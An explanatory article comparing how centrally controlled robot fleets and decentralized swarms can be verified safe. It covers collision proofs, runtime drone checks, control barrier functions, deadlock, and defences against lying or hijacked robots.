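Breaking a group goal into local situations, as Coppola does, also keeps the proof from growing with the swarm. A robot that can detect only whether each of the eight squares around it is occupied has $2^8 = 256$ possible surroundings, however large the swarm is. Coppola used such local descriptions to check pattern-forming rules for safety, deadlock (every robot stops too early) and livelock (the robots keep moving but never finish). This approach gives designers less freedom, because not every group goal can be broken down this way.

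### Collisions are missing from most of these proofs

Most of these results concern whether the swarm does its job. They provide little evidence about collisions, because the models simplify or leave out physical contact.

| Work | Robots covered | Property checked | Treatment of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 2 or 3 | Separated robots rejoin | Assumes that robots never share a square |
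| Konur and colleagues | 100 to 500 | The swarm keeps enough energy | Leaves out positions and avoidance |
| Kouvaros and Lomuscio, alpha algorithm | Any number | Separated robots rejoin | Leaves out avoidance; all robots start on one square |
| Kouvaros and Lomuscio, beta algorithm | 16 or more | The swarm forms one lasting cluster | Lets robots share squares |
| Lomuscio and Pirovano | Any number | Two food items arrive in time | Leaves out positions |

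Dixon and colleagues assumed in their model that two robots never occupy the same square, so a search of the model cannot test whether they would. Even proving this condition would not rule out collisions, because two robots facing each other could swap squares in a single step without ever sharing one. Real robots would crash if they tried this. One of the paper's counterexamples includes such a swap, between a robot moving south and another moving north. The swap does not undermine the finding about lost robots, which Dixon and colleagues also obtained without one.

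In the beta example, the arena has only 25 squares. A claim about every swarm of 16 or more robots includes swarms of 26, which could not fit unless some robots shared a square.

None of the five models includes a person. A person walking among the robots would increase the number of states, and because people follow no local rule, the model would have to allow for any plausible movement.

Some protection against collisions is easier to prove than group behaviour, because the argument does not depend on how many robots there are. Suppose that a wheeled robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It stops within

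$$v t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 \text{ metres}$$

Two such robots that meet head-on need 0.9 metres between them to stop without colliding. If every robot brakes whenever it detects anything within, say, 1 metre in any direction, no two robots will collide, however large the swarm is. The proof assumes that the brakes and sensors work, and it would not have helped the drones in Melbourne, which could not hold their position in the wind. The braking rule also leaves the robots stuck facing each other. A rule that gets them moving again must still prevent collisions, and the engineer then has to consider the interactions between robots again.

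Field tests could show whether the assumptions behind a proof are realistic, but such tests are rare. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports a survey of 330 recent papers on new methods for controlling swarms, verifying them or managing their tasks. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and only 1% tested swarms of more than three drones. The system described in the paper adds checks during operation, which can respond to conditions that nobody put in the model.

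### Is a centrally controlled fleet easier to verify?

Central control does not reduce the number of physical situations. Ten robots with 300 states each still have $5.9 \times 10^{24}$ combinations. The model must also include the controller's memory, including its map, its list of tasks and any orders still on their way to the robots.

A central controller can greatly reduce the number of possible orders in which robots act. If ten swarm robots each act once in a round, one after another, there are $10!$ possible orders, or about 3.6 million. If a controller moves all ten at the same moment, there is only one. In Dixon and colleagues' models, tracking flexible turn-taking multiplied the number of states by 4 for two robots and by 21 for three.

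This advantage depends on reliable radio links. If any of the ten robots may have missed the latest order, the model has to include all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of which robots received it and which did not. A central controller with unreliable links can therefore be nearly as hard to verify as a swarm.

Engineers have one program to examine in both a centrally controlled fleet and a swarm of identical robots, since every robot in the swarm runs a copy of the same code. The swarm's program is often much shorter. The alpha algorithm fits into a few lines, while a warehouse planner has to handle routes, priorities, charging and breakdowns. Swarms are difficult to verify because of how the copies interact, whereas a planner's own code may be complex enough to make verification difficult.

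A scripted fleet is the easiest to check because it has only one intended run. For a show with 500 drones, a computer can compare all 124,750 pairs of paths at each moment and confirm that the drones stay far enough apart. The proof holds only if the crew loads the same paths and settings that the computer checked. The Orlando show could have passed such a check if it had been run before the crew set the show's centre.

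### Finding the best rules and checking given rules

Central control has a clearer advantage in planning. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) compares how hard it is to find the best plan when one controller decides and when several robots decide separately. In its models, actions have uncertain results and every step earns a reward. The planner has to determine whether any plan reaches a given expected total reward within a set number of steps, which must be smaller than the number of states.

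| Who decides | What they can observe | Difficulty of finding the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | The complete state | P-complete |
| One controller | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more robots | Each a part, which together give the complete state | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more robots | Each a part, which even together may be incomplete | NEXP-complete |

A computer can solve a problem in P in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. PSPACE limits memory in the same way, but not time. For a problem in NEXP, even writing down and checking a proposed answer may take exponential time. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no fast method can always find the best plan for separate robots.

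When the robots' observations together give the complete state, the difficulty comes from dividing that information between robots that cannot pool it. The problem is then NEXP-complete even with only two robots, whereas it would be in P for a single controller that received all the observations.

Bernstein and colleagues proved this with a puzzle about tiling a huge board, where only certain tiles may lie next to each other. Each of two robots receives the location of one square, without knowing the other's, and has to name a tile for it. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match, and if the squares are neighbours, the tiles must be allowed next to each other. The robots can be sure of success only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the whole board beforehand. A few digits can give the size of an enormous board, so a problem with a very short description can require an enormous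 plan.

The result is about the worst case, and many practical tasks are easier. Central planning for many robots is not easy either, because "fast" here is relative to the size of a full list of states and actions. Ten robots with five possible moves each already have $5^{10}$, almost ten million, joint moves at every step. Engineers also rarely need the best possible rules, only ones that are good enough and safe.

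The result also does not show that swarms are harder to verify, because the added difficulty lies in finding the local rules. Once those rules are fixed, Bernstein and colleagues treat the robots as a single controller that receives all their observations and issues all their actions, although each robot's action still depends only on what that robot has observed. Calculating how well the rules perform is then the same kind of problem as it is for a central controller that sees part of the state.

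## Can robots check for danger as they move?

Robots can use their current measurements to check for danger as they work, in addition to relying on proofs made before deployment. In *runtime verification*, a program repeatedly tests whether a safety property will hold for the next few seconds, so that the robots can react before they violate it. Looking a few seconds ahead takes far less computation than searching every state of a swarm.

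*Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) describes a way for vehicles with no central computer to check for danger as they move. Each vehicle calculates its reachable set, all the positions and speeds it could have within a given time, allowing for uncertainty. A vehicle needs only its own set to check whether it could leave its permitted area. To check for a collision, it also needs the other vehicle's set, and checking a rule about the whole group may require every vehicle's set.

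### Eight drones outdoors

Grant Phillips, Hoang-Dung Tran and Justin Bradley adapted this method for eight small drones in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*. They found central checking too unreliable with radios light enough for the drones to carry, so each drone runs its own check every half second:

1. The drone measures its position and velocity, and calculates a box containing everywhere it could be in the next four seconds on its current course.
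2. It broadcasts the box, with the time at which the box expires.
3. When it receives another drone's box that has not expired, it tests whether the two boxes overlap.
4. If they do, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

The program starts with a rough, oversized box and shrinks it by recalculating with shorter and shorter time steps. The drones stopped refining the box after about 5 milliseconds because further work made little difference. A full check took 500 to 520 milliseconds on average, including 300 to 500 milliseconds for broadcasting.

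To test the system, the researchers had the drones follow a target on the ground along paths that kept the drones apart. The ground station then ordered all of them to the same point at the same height, to imitate a fault in the swarm's controller. The drones detected the conflicts an average of 3.2 seconds ahead and braked. In this test, the local checks overrode a dangerous central command, so a centrally controlled fleet could use the same safeguard.

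Phillips and colleagues report that the drones detected all 140 deliberate attempts to force a collision, but it is unclear what they counted as an attempt. They may have counted one per drone per flight, since they also give 140 as the total number of flights by individual drones. Six flights of the full eight-drone swarm account for 48 of those, and the paper does not explain the other 92.

How much the result proves depends on the number of independent tests. After 140 independent successes, an engineer could be 95% confident that the check misses no more than about 2% of conflicts. But eight drones that respond to one command in the same wind are not eight independent tests. With only six independent successes, the miss rate could be as high as 39% at the same confidence level.

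Even six swarm flights are unusual in this field, since only 8% of the papers that Phillips and colleagues surveyed included any outdoor experiment.

### Two drones on a collision course

Suppose two drones fly straight towards each other at 3 metres per second each, and each drone's position is uncertain by 1.5 metres. In four seconds a drone covers 12 metres, so its box reaches 13.5 metres ahead. Measuring from the first drone's estimated position gives these boxes:

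| Distance between the drones | First drone's box | Second drone's box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | −1.5 to 13.5 m | 16.5 to 31.5 m | A gap of 3 m, so both fly on |
| 25 m | −1.5 to 13.5 m | 11.5 to 26.5 m | An overlap of 2 m, so both brake |

The boxes first touch when the drones are 27 metres apart. The drones approach each other at 6 metres per second, so when a message arrives half a second late, they are already 24 metres apart and four seconds from meeting. If that message is lost, they get another 3 metres closer before the next one arrives. At their top speed of 10 metres per second each, they get 10 metres closer every half second.

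The example leaves out errors in measured velocity, which Phillips and colleagues also allow for. An error of half a metre per second would lengthen each box by 2 metres, and the boxes would then overlap even at 30 metres.

Some alarms will be false because each box covers the whole four seconds, so two drones that would cross the same point three seconds apart still brake. Missed alarms are more dangerous, and they can occur because the calculation assumes that a drone keeps its current velocity. Its box therefore doesn't cover everywhere it could reach by manoeuvring. For example, the box of a hovering drone is little larger than its position error, even though the drone could set off a moment later. The next broadcast corrects this if it arrives in time.

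The check also covers only things that broadcast a box, so a bird, a person or a drone with a dead radio would not trigger it. It uses no sensor to detect other drones, and the Melbourne show drones also lacked one.

### Lost and late messages

On average, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. The team could not have found this in their simulator, which modelled an ideal network.

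A single lost message matters little if the next one arrives. Phillips and colleagues put the chance that at least one of five messages gets through at 99%, assuming each has an independent 40% chance of being lost ($1 - 0.4^5$). Real losses often come together, for example when something blocks a radio for several seconds, and the chance could then be much lower.

They also worked out how often the drones must broadcast for five messages to arrive before a collision. Let $T$ be the time that the boxes look ahead, $\tau$ the broadcast delay and $T_v$ the time between messages. The fifth message leaves four intervals after the first and arrives $\tau$ later, so

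$$4T_v + \tau \leq T, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_v \leq \frac{T - \tau}{4}$$

The paper's formula has $T + \tau$ in place of $T - \tau$, which looks like a sign error because the printed version would let drones with slower radios broadcast less often. With a four-second horizon and a half-second delay, the correct limit is 0.875 seconds between messages. The printed formula allows 1.125 seconds, and the fifth message would then arrive a second after the collision. The error did not endanger the test flights, because the drones broadcast every half second.

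The drones also need time to brake. At half-second intervals, the fifth message arrives 2.5 seconds after the first was sent, which leaves 1.5 seconds. Two drones approaching at top speed would then be 30 metres apart, and each would have to brake at more than 3.3 metres per second squared.

Message delays also varied. In the first phase of the trials, every message in an eight-drone flight arrived within a second, but in the second phase the slowest took 2.8 seconds. A box that arrives that late has only 1.2 seconds left before it expires. In the first phase, two of the eight drones also had much longer worst-case delays than the rest, although all eight had identical hardware and software. The researchers did not investigate the cause.

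According to Phillips and colleagues, the drones' computers could in theory check boxes from a swarm of 3,968. That figure is based on timings from the first phase, and the second phase's slower overlap tests would lower it to about 630. The radio network would fail long before either limit. Eight drones send 16 boxes a second over a shared network, and a hundred would send 200. Phillips and colleagues expect that swarms of thousands would need a protocol that gives each drone its own time slot, but they flew no more than eight drones.

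### Control barrier functions

Braking to a halt at the first overlap is a blunt response. A *control barrier function* instead slows robots gradually as they get closer to danger. The engineer chooses a function $h$ that is positive when the robots are safe and zero at the limit of safety. For two robots a distance $d$ apart that must stay at least $D$ apart, a simple choice is

$$h = d^2 - D^2$$

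At every moment, the robots may choose only velocities that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. When the robots are far apart, $h$ is large and they may approach quickly. At the limit, $h$ is zero and the distance between them may not shrink any further. Robots that start safe and always satisfy the inequality therefore stay safe.

If the robots move straight towards each other, the inequality limits the speed at which the gap closes to $\gamma(d^2 - D^2)/2d$. With $D = 1$ metre and $\gamma = 1$ per second, the limits are:

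| Distance apart | Fastest permitted closing speed |
|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.33 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.75 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.42 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.10 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 |

The controller takes the velocity planned for the robot's task and finds the closest velocity that satisfies the inequality for every neighbour. A robot with no neighbours nearby keeps its planned velocity.

This simple version, from *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022), assumes that robots can change velocity instantly. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) accounts for limits on braking by including the stopping distance in $h$.

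### One calculation for all, or a share for each

The inequality limits how fast two robots approach each other, which depends on both of their velocities. A central controller can choose all the velocities in one optimisation. In a swarm, each robot chooses its own velocity, so engineers divide the permitted approach speed between the two robots.

This division makes the robots' speed limits stricter. Suppose one robot is parked and another is driving towards it from 3 metres away. A central controller can let the moving robot use the whole 1.33 metres per second. With equal shares, the moving robot gets only 0.67, even though the parked robot uses none of its share.

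Wang and colleagues simulated 20 robots that started in a circle and had to swap places with the robots opposite. No robots collided, either under central control or when each robot handled its own share of collision avoidance. The centrally controlled robots had crossed by time step 1,000, whereas the paper shows the others arriving at step 5,000. The comparison is not exact, because the robots in the second simulation differed in how strongly they steered towards their goals. The researchers attribute the slower crossing to the lack of central coordination, which makes robots intervene earlier.

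Dividing the problem saves a great deal of computing time. For 20 robots, a central controller has up to 190 pairs to consider, and for 100 robots it has up to 4,950. In the same paper, both methods considered only nearby pairs:

| Robots | One central calculation | Calculation on each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.8 ms | 6.0 ms |
| 60 | 28.8 ms | 6.0 ms |
| 100 | 238.3 ms | 8.1 ms |

These times come from a 2.6 GHz laptop, and a faster computer would move the point at which central control becomes too slow. They also leave out the time needed to collect every robot's position and send each robot its orders.

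Equal shares suit identical robots, but when robots differ, the more nimble one can do more of the avoiding. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, divide the limit in proportion to acceleration, so a robot that can accelerate three times as hard as its neighbour takes three quarters of it. Two of their three methods require each robot to have its neighbour's acceleration limit, which it must receive by radio or infer from the neighbour's type. The third uses only the robot's own limits and what it senses.

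In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 30 robots of five types. With equal shares, robots that could only drive forwards had no permitted move 13.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for robots that could move in any direction. Basing the shares on what each robot could do at that moment cut the 13.5% to 6.6%.

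A robot could avoid relying on its neighbours by assuming that they might move in the most dangerous way possible. When Kim and colleagues tested this in groups of 20 and 30, most robots froze and fewer than 5% reached their goals. With the adjusted shares, 94.7% arrived in groups of 20 and 89.6% in groups of 30. However, in groups of 30, pairs using the adjusted shares came closer than the set safety distance about five times per run, compared with one to three times when the robots assumed the worst. These pairs were too close by only about 2 centimetres on average.

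The mathematical guarantee holds only while every robot has a permitted move, so violations can still happen. A robot may be able to avoid each neighbour separately but not all of them at once, for example when one approaches from the left and another from the right. In Kim and colleagues' method, a robot in that position brakes as hard as it can. Wang and colleagues (2017) propose a stricter barrier function that always leaves enough room to brake to a standstill. This guarantees safety in their model but makes the robots more cautious. In a simulation with two robots, the stricter function changed their planned movements for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the ordinary version.

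### Deadlock

Two robots that obey a barrier function can still deadlock, each blocking the other from reaching its goal. Grover and colleagues proved that this always happens under the simple barrier function when the robots head straight for each other and each has its goal on the same line, beyond the other's starting point. Making one robot drive more aggressively than the other does not prevent the deadlock.

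The robots slow down as they approach and stop at the minimum distance. Driving forwards would break the inequality, and driving sideways, though permitted, would bring a robot no closer to its goal. The permitted velocity closest to "straight ahead" is zero, so both robots stand still. In a trial with three real robots, someone had to move them by hand.

This can also happen under central control. Suppose the two robots are at the minimum distance and their planned speeds towards each other are $a$ and $b$. A central controller that makes the smallest total change to these speeds gives the first robot $(a-b)/2$ and the second $(b-a)/2$. If $a$ is larger, the first robot advances and the second backs away. But in the model of Grover and colleagues, a robot's planned speed is proportional to its distance from its goal, so $a$ falls and $b$ rises until they are equal and both robots stop.

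A central controller needs a rule for which robot gives way. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) provide one in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, for robots driving along straight corridors that cross in a shared zone. The controller collects every robot's position and speed, and uses a table of preferences for which robot should yield to which. The preferences influence the robots' accelerations before a conflict becomes urgent, without fixing the order of crossing in advance. Rostomyan and colleagues prove that deadlock cannot occur if the table and the robots' normal driving meet certain conditions, but they have tested the controller only in simulation.

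Swarms can use similar rules without a central controller. Wang and colleagues have robots that detect a deadlock all turn to the same side, like drivers following a traffic rule. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) has one robot speed up and the other slow down when two would block each other, using the smallest change that makes one twice as fast as the other. Small random pushes can also free robots, but Grover and colleagues warn that the robots may get stuck again. They offer a procedure that provably frees them, and demonstrate it with two and three robots. The number of possible deadlock arrangements grows very quickly with the size of the group.

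Deadlocked drones can wait only as long as their batteries last, because hovering uses power. The drones that Phillips and colleagues flew also stop after every alarm and wait until the ground station releases them.

### When every robot passes and the group fails

Collision rules apply to pairs of robots, so two robots can check them together. Other rules apply to the whole group, which can break them even when every robot passes its own check. Suppose an area may hold at most two drones at once, and three drones each have permission to enter. If all three enter, the group breaks the rule even though each drone acted within its permission.

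Shared limits create the same problem. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) simulated four surveillance robots that could transmit up to 500 bytes each but no more than 900 together. Each robot sent 300 bytes, within its own limit, but the total of 1,200 exceeded the team's limit.

An engineer could avoid this by lowering each robot's limit to 225 bytes. Four robots together could then never exceed 900 bytes, and nobody would have to add up their totals. But a robot that needed to send 300 bytes could not do so, even if the other three sent nothing. Dividing a closing speed into equal shares has the same drawback, because a robot cannot use what its neighbour leaves over.

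The alternative is a group-level monitor that collects reports from all the robots. Kekatos and colleagues give each robot and each squad its own monitor, with a mission monitor above them. Missing reports can make a group-level monitor's result wrong. If one of the four 300-byte reports is lost, the remaining three add up to exactly 900, and a simple monitor would show that the team had kept to its budget.

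Their monitor therefore distinguishes between "no violation" and "unknown". It detects lost reports from gaps in their numbering and uses a separate clock to detect when a robot has gone silent. Four simulated missions were each run without faults, with a lost report and with a silent robot. A central monitor that ignored missing evidence wrongly gave the all-clear nine times, while the new monitor never did. The new monitor did not recover the missing information, but returned "unknown" in those cases. Because these were controlled simulations with planted violations, they test the monitor's logic but do not show how often it would succeed in the field.

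The operator also has to choose how long a robot may be silent before the monitor reports it. In the simulations, a limit of two seconds caused about three false warnings per mission. A limit of ten seconds caused none, but the monitor took about nine seconds to detect a robot that had lost contact. Kekatos and colleagues preferred five seconds, which caused about one false warning every two missions.

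The mission monitor is a central component, even when the robots decide their own movements. If it fails, the robots can keep working, but nothing checks the group's rules. The design by Tran and colleagues avoids this by having each robot collect every other robot's set and do the group check itself. Radio losses make that hard to do quickly. If 60% of messages arrive, as in the outdoor trials, and losses are independent, each drone in a group of eight would receive boxes from all seven others in only about 3% of rounds. Over the four seconds for which a box stays valid, the drone would receive at least one from every other drone more than 99% of the time, but some of those boxes would be several seconds old.

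## How much harm can one lying or hijacked robot do?

The safety checks robots make as they move depend on other robots reporting their positions and plans truthfully. A *Byzantine robot* sends false or inconsistent information, because of a fault or because someone has taken control of it. It can do more damage than a robot that breaks down, since the others act on what it sends. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a plan when some of them are traitors.

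### How a false report spreads

Robots in a swarm often have to agree on a number, such as a heading or a temperature. In the simplest method, each robot repeatedly replaces its number with the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. If every robot is honest and messages can travel across the whole group, the numbers converge.

Suppose five robots, all in radio range of one another, are meant to replace their temperature estimates with the group's average in each round. Four have measured 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees, and the fifth falsely reports 100. The first average is 29.2. If the fifth robot keeps reporting 100, the next two averages are 43.4 and 54.7, and after ten rounds the honest robots' estimates reach about 90.5.

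LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, point out that a single member can bring a whole group to any value by holding its own value there. A sensor stuck at 100 would have the same effect as a deliberate attack. In a larger group, the error also reaches robots that never receive the false report directly, because their honest neighbours pass it on.

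### Discarding the highest and lowest values

LeBlanc and colleagues studied a defence called trimmed averaging. The engineer first chooses $F$, the number of liars the group should tolerate. Each robot then discards the $F$ highest of the values above its own and the $F$ lowest of the values below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It averages whatever is left with its own value. For a robot that holds 12, the rule gives these results:

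| All values, including the robot's own 12 | $F$ | Values kept | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 100 | 1 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 100, 100 | 1 | 11, 12, 13, 100 | 34 |
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 100, 100 | 2 | 12, 13 | 12.5 |

If there are at most $F$ liars, every honest robot's value stays within the range of the honest robots' starting values. In this example, a liar can't push the result above 13, but it can report 13 every time and pull the other robots towards that value. This influence is acceptable when every value in the range is safe.

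The rule works less well for detecting rare dangers. If one honest robot measures 60 degrees because it is next to a fire, its neighbours will discard that reading just as they would a false one, so alarms need a different rule.

Trimming also works only for quantities that several robots can measure. When a robot broadcasts its own position, its neighbours may have no other reports to compare with it. In the outdoor trials by Phillips and colleagues, a drone that broadcast a false box of possible positions could have made the others brake for no reason, or hidden a real conflict from them. Sensors that detect neighbours directly would let robots check these broadcasts independently.

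### The one-third limit

Lamport and colleagues asked how many traitors a group can tolerate when a traitor may tell different members different things. In their problem, one member, the commander, sends an order to the others. All the loyal members must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order it sent. Without signed messages, this is possible only if the group has more than three times as many members as traitors, so it takes at least four robots to tolerate one traitor and seven to tolerate two.

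Three robots are too few even for one traitor. Suppose robot A gives an order to B and C, who then tell each other what they received. B receives "left" from A, but C reports that A said "right". There are two possible explanations:

- A is honest and ordered "left", and C is lying. B must then go left.
- A is lying and gave B and C different orders, and C is honest.

B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must go left in both. By the same reasoning, C must follow the "right" it received from A. So when A is the liar, the two honest robots go different ways. A fourth robot solves the problem, because B, C and D can compare three reports and follow the majority.

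Unforgeable signatures remove the limit because C can no longer misreport what A ordered. They protect the group only while each robot's signing key stays secret.

Radio broadcasts also help, because a liar that broadcasts has to send every listener the same message. If all the robots are in range of one another, trimmed averaging can then tolerate any number of liars below half. A group of eleven could tolerate five liars, compared with three under the classical limit. The two limits apply to different tasks, however, because trimmed averaging only brings the honest robots' values closer and closer, whereas the generals have to agree on one exact order.

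### When many links are not enough

Most robots in a large swarm are out of range of most others, so trimmed averaging works only on some networks. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example in which it fails even with no liars. Eight robots form two groups of four, and each robot is linked to the other three in its group and to two in the other group. One group holds the value 10 and the other holds 20. With $F = 2$, every robot discards the two values it receives from the other group, so no robot ever changes its value.

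To rule out such stalemates, LeBlanc and colleagues consider every pair of separate groups, $S_1$ and $S_2$, that anyone could pick from the network. Let $X(S)$ be the number of robots in group $S$ that have at least $F+1$ neighbours outside it. At least one of these conditions must hold for every pair:

$$X(S_1) = |S_1|, \qquad X(S_2) = |S_2|, \qquad X(S_1) + X(S_2) \geq F+1$$

A robot discards at most $F$ values on each side of its own, so a robot with $F+1$ outside neighbours still uses some outside information. If there are $F+1$ such robots, at least one of them is honest. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that, in a fixed network with up to $F$ liars that broadcast, trimmed averaging always works if the network meets this condition and can fail if it does not.

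A large swarm may contain many liars scattered across it. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) covers the case in which each honest robot has at most $F$ lying neighbours, however many liars the whole swarm contains. The honest robots can then still reach agreement if, in every pair of non-overlapping groups, at least one robot has $2F+1$ or more neighbours outside its own group.

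Checking such conditions takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs of groups to check grows quickly, from about 86,500 for eleven robots to about 1.7 billion for twenty. Robots can skip the check if they divide an area into territories and communicate with those in neighbouring territories. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that this layout always has enough links to reject one liar.

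### Why movement can break the condition

Radio links appear and disappear as robots move, so a network that meets the condition at one moment may fail it the next. *Resilient Consensus Through Event-based Communication* (2018) includes a network with just enough links to tolerate two liars. Losing any link breaks the condition, which could happen when one robot turns a corner.

*A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) describes one remedy, in which robots remember the values they received over a recent period and trim the extreme ones. The links between robots then have to be sufficient over the period as a whole, rather than at every moment. But the robots need more memory and use some outdated values.

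Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, instead restrict how the robots move. They prove that $n$ robots can tolerate $F$ liars if every honest robot always has at least

$$F + \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2} \right\rfloor$$

neighbours, where the brackets mean rounding down. A robot can check this simply by counting. They build the requirement into a control barrier function, together with collision avoidance.

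In their simulation, eleven robots with a radio range of 3 metres tried to drive off in four different directions. Two were liars that broadcast random values. Each honest robot needed seven neighbours, so the robots stopped spreading out after a while, and the honest ones reached agreement. In a search team of a hundred robots guarding against two liars, each robot would need 52 neighbours, so the team could hardly spread through a building.

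The liars also affected where the others went. The robots told one another how well connected they were, and when the liars understated this, the honest robots stayed closer to them and the group became more compact. Lee and Panagou assume that liars send false messages but move as they should, so their guarantee doesn't cover a hijacked robot that rams its neighbours.

### Making robots pay to report

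Trimming limits the effect of each lie, but the liar can keep sending more. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tried to make liars lose influence over time by using a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. Each robot in their swarm stores a full copy, the robots take turns adding blocks of entries, and a majority has to agree on the contents. The record also contains a program, called a smart contract, which every robot runs on the same entries.

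Up to 24 small wheeled robots drove at random over a floor of 1,444 black and white tiles and had to estimate the percentage of white ones, which was 25%. They could communicate only within about 10 centimetres. The smart contract handled their estimates as follows:

1. It gives every robot 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so free tokens become rarer over time.
2. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
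3. When the contract has received as many estimates as there are robots, it rejects those too far from the swarm's current estimate and averages the rest.
4. Robots with accepted estimates get their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of what the rejected robots paid.

For example, if the contract rejects three of sixteen estimates, the other thirteen robots gain about 9.2 tokens each. A robot that keeps sending bad estimates soon has too few tokens to send more.

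Strobel and colleagues made 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the 24 robots always report 0% white. They ran each setting five times with real robots and twenty times in simulation. With no liars, the median error was 0.6 percentage points, and with nine it stayed below 2.2. With nine liars, a plain average would be about 9.4 points too low, even if every honest robot were exactly right. In simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, with a quarter of the robots lying, the median error stayed below 3 points.

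The margin may have been narrow. The 2023 paper gives the rejection threshold as 20 percentage points, but a later paper from the same laboratory gives it as 10, which fits the results better. With nine liars, the first average would be about 15.6%, so a 20-point threshold would have accepted the false reports of 0%. A 10-point threshold would reject them but only just accept the honest reports of 25%, which are 9.4 points from the average.

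The method also has drawbacks. The robots took longer to agree when more of them lied, because the contract accepted fewer estimates in a given time. In an hour-long test with eight real robots, average processor use was 31.3% with the blockchain and 5.3% without it, and memory use reached 40.5% instead of 24.7%. The robots added no more than one block every 15 seconds. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 15 metres in that time, so each robot has to run its own collision avoidance. Strobel and colleagues suggest keeping time-critical decisions local. In one simulated run, two honest robots earned much less than the others because their early estimates happened to be poor.

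Every robot stores the same blockchain record of who reported what, so accident investigators could get the whole swarm's history from a single robot recovered from a wreck. But if attackers control more than half the robots, nobody can trust the record.

### Voting robots out

The 2023 experiments used a fixed group of robots. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) studied swarms that new robots can join during operation, and showed in simulation how the earlier filter fails there. Four liars in an initial group of eight pulled the estimate towards zero, so the filter rejected honest robots that joined later as outliers. Liars that reported 9 points below the current estimate stayed under the 10-point threshold and gradually lowered the estimate.

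In the new design, each robot identifies suspects using its own method and submits a list of them. The smart contract removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. A newcomer must contribute a set number of valid estimates before it may vote.

That waiting period made a large difference in one simulated test. Pairs of liars joined twelve honest robots after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more liars joined each time the swarm removed a robot. When newcomers could vote after a single valid estimate, the liars voted out the honest robots and made up as much as 100% of the swarm. When newcomers had to supply ten valid estimates first, the share of liars still reached 80% at one point, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when the researchers had stopped adding liars.

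The swarm also removed honest robots by mistake, especially when the liars were subtle. The detection method treats three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, but honest robots also report similar estimates once they have measured the floor well. The hardware evidence is thin because Zakir and colleagues made only one run with eight real robots for each of the four settings they tested, compared with ten runs for each simulated setting. In the hardware runs, the numbers of robots changed roughly as they had in the simulations.

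### One break-in, many robots

These defences all assume that an attacker controls only some of the robots. In a centrally controlled fleet, the controller can compare every robot's report directly, however the robots are linked to each other, and can cut off a suspect robot with one command. But anyone who takes over the controller can command every robot at once, even if all the robots are honest.

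An attacker who wants to control a swarm may have to break into many robots separately. That protection disappears if the robots share a software flaw, an update channel or a secret key. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any one robot, and the swarm fails once the liars exceed the classical limit:

| Robots | Liars tolerated | Chance of failure with separate break-ins | Chance of failure with one shared flaw |
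|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 10% |
| 12 | 3 | 2.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 33 | Less than one in ten billion | 10% |

A flaw shared by every robot can make them all fail together (a common-mode failure), so adding robots does not reduce the risk. If an attacker has a 10% chance of exploiting that flaw, the swarm is as exposed as a fleet whose central controller has a 10% chance of being broken into.

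Commercial robots often share flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes several cases from that year, and TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) covers another, which The Verge investigated.

| Robots | What an intruder could have done | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 EDU humanoids | Control movement, cameras and speakers from Bluetooth range | Cloud service fixed in July; new robot software in September |
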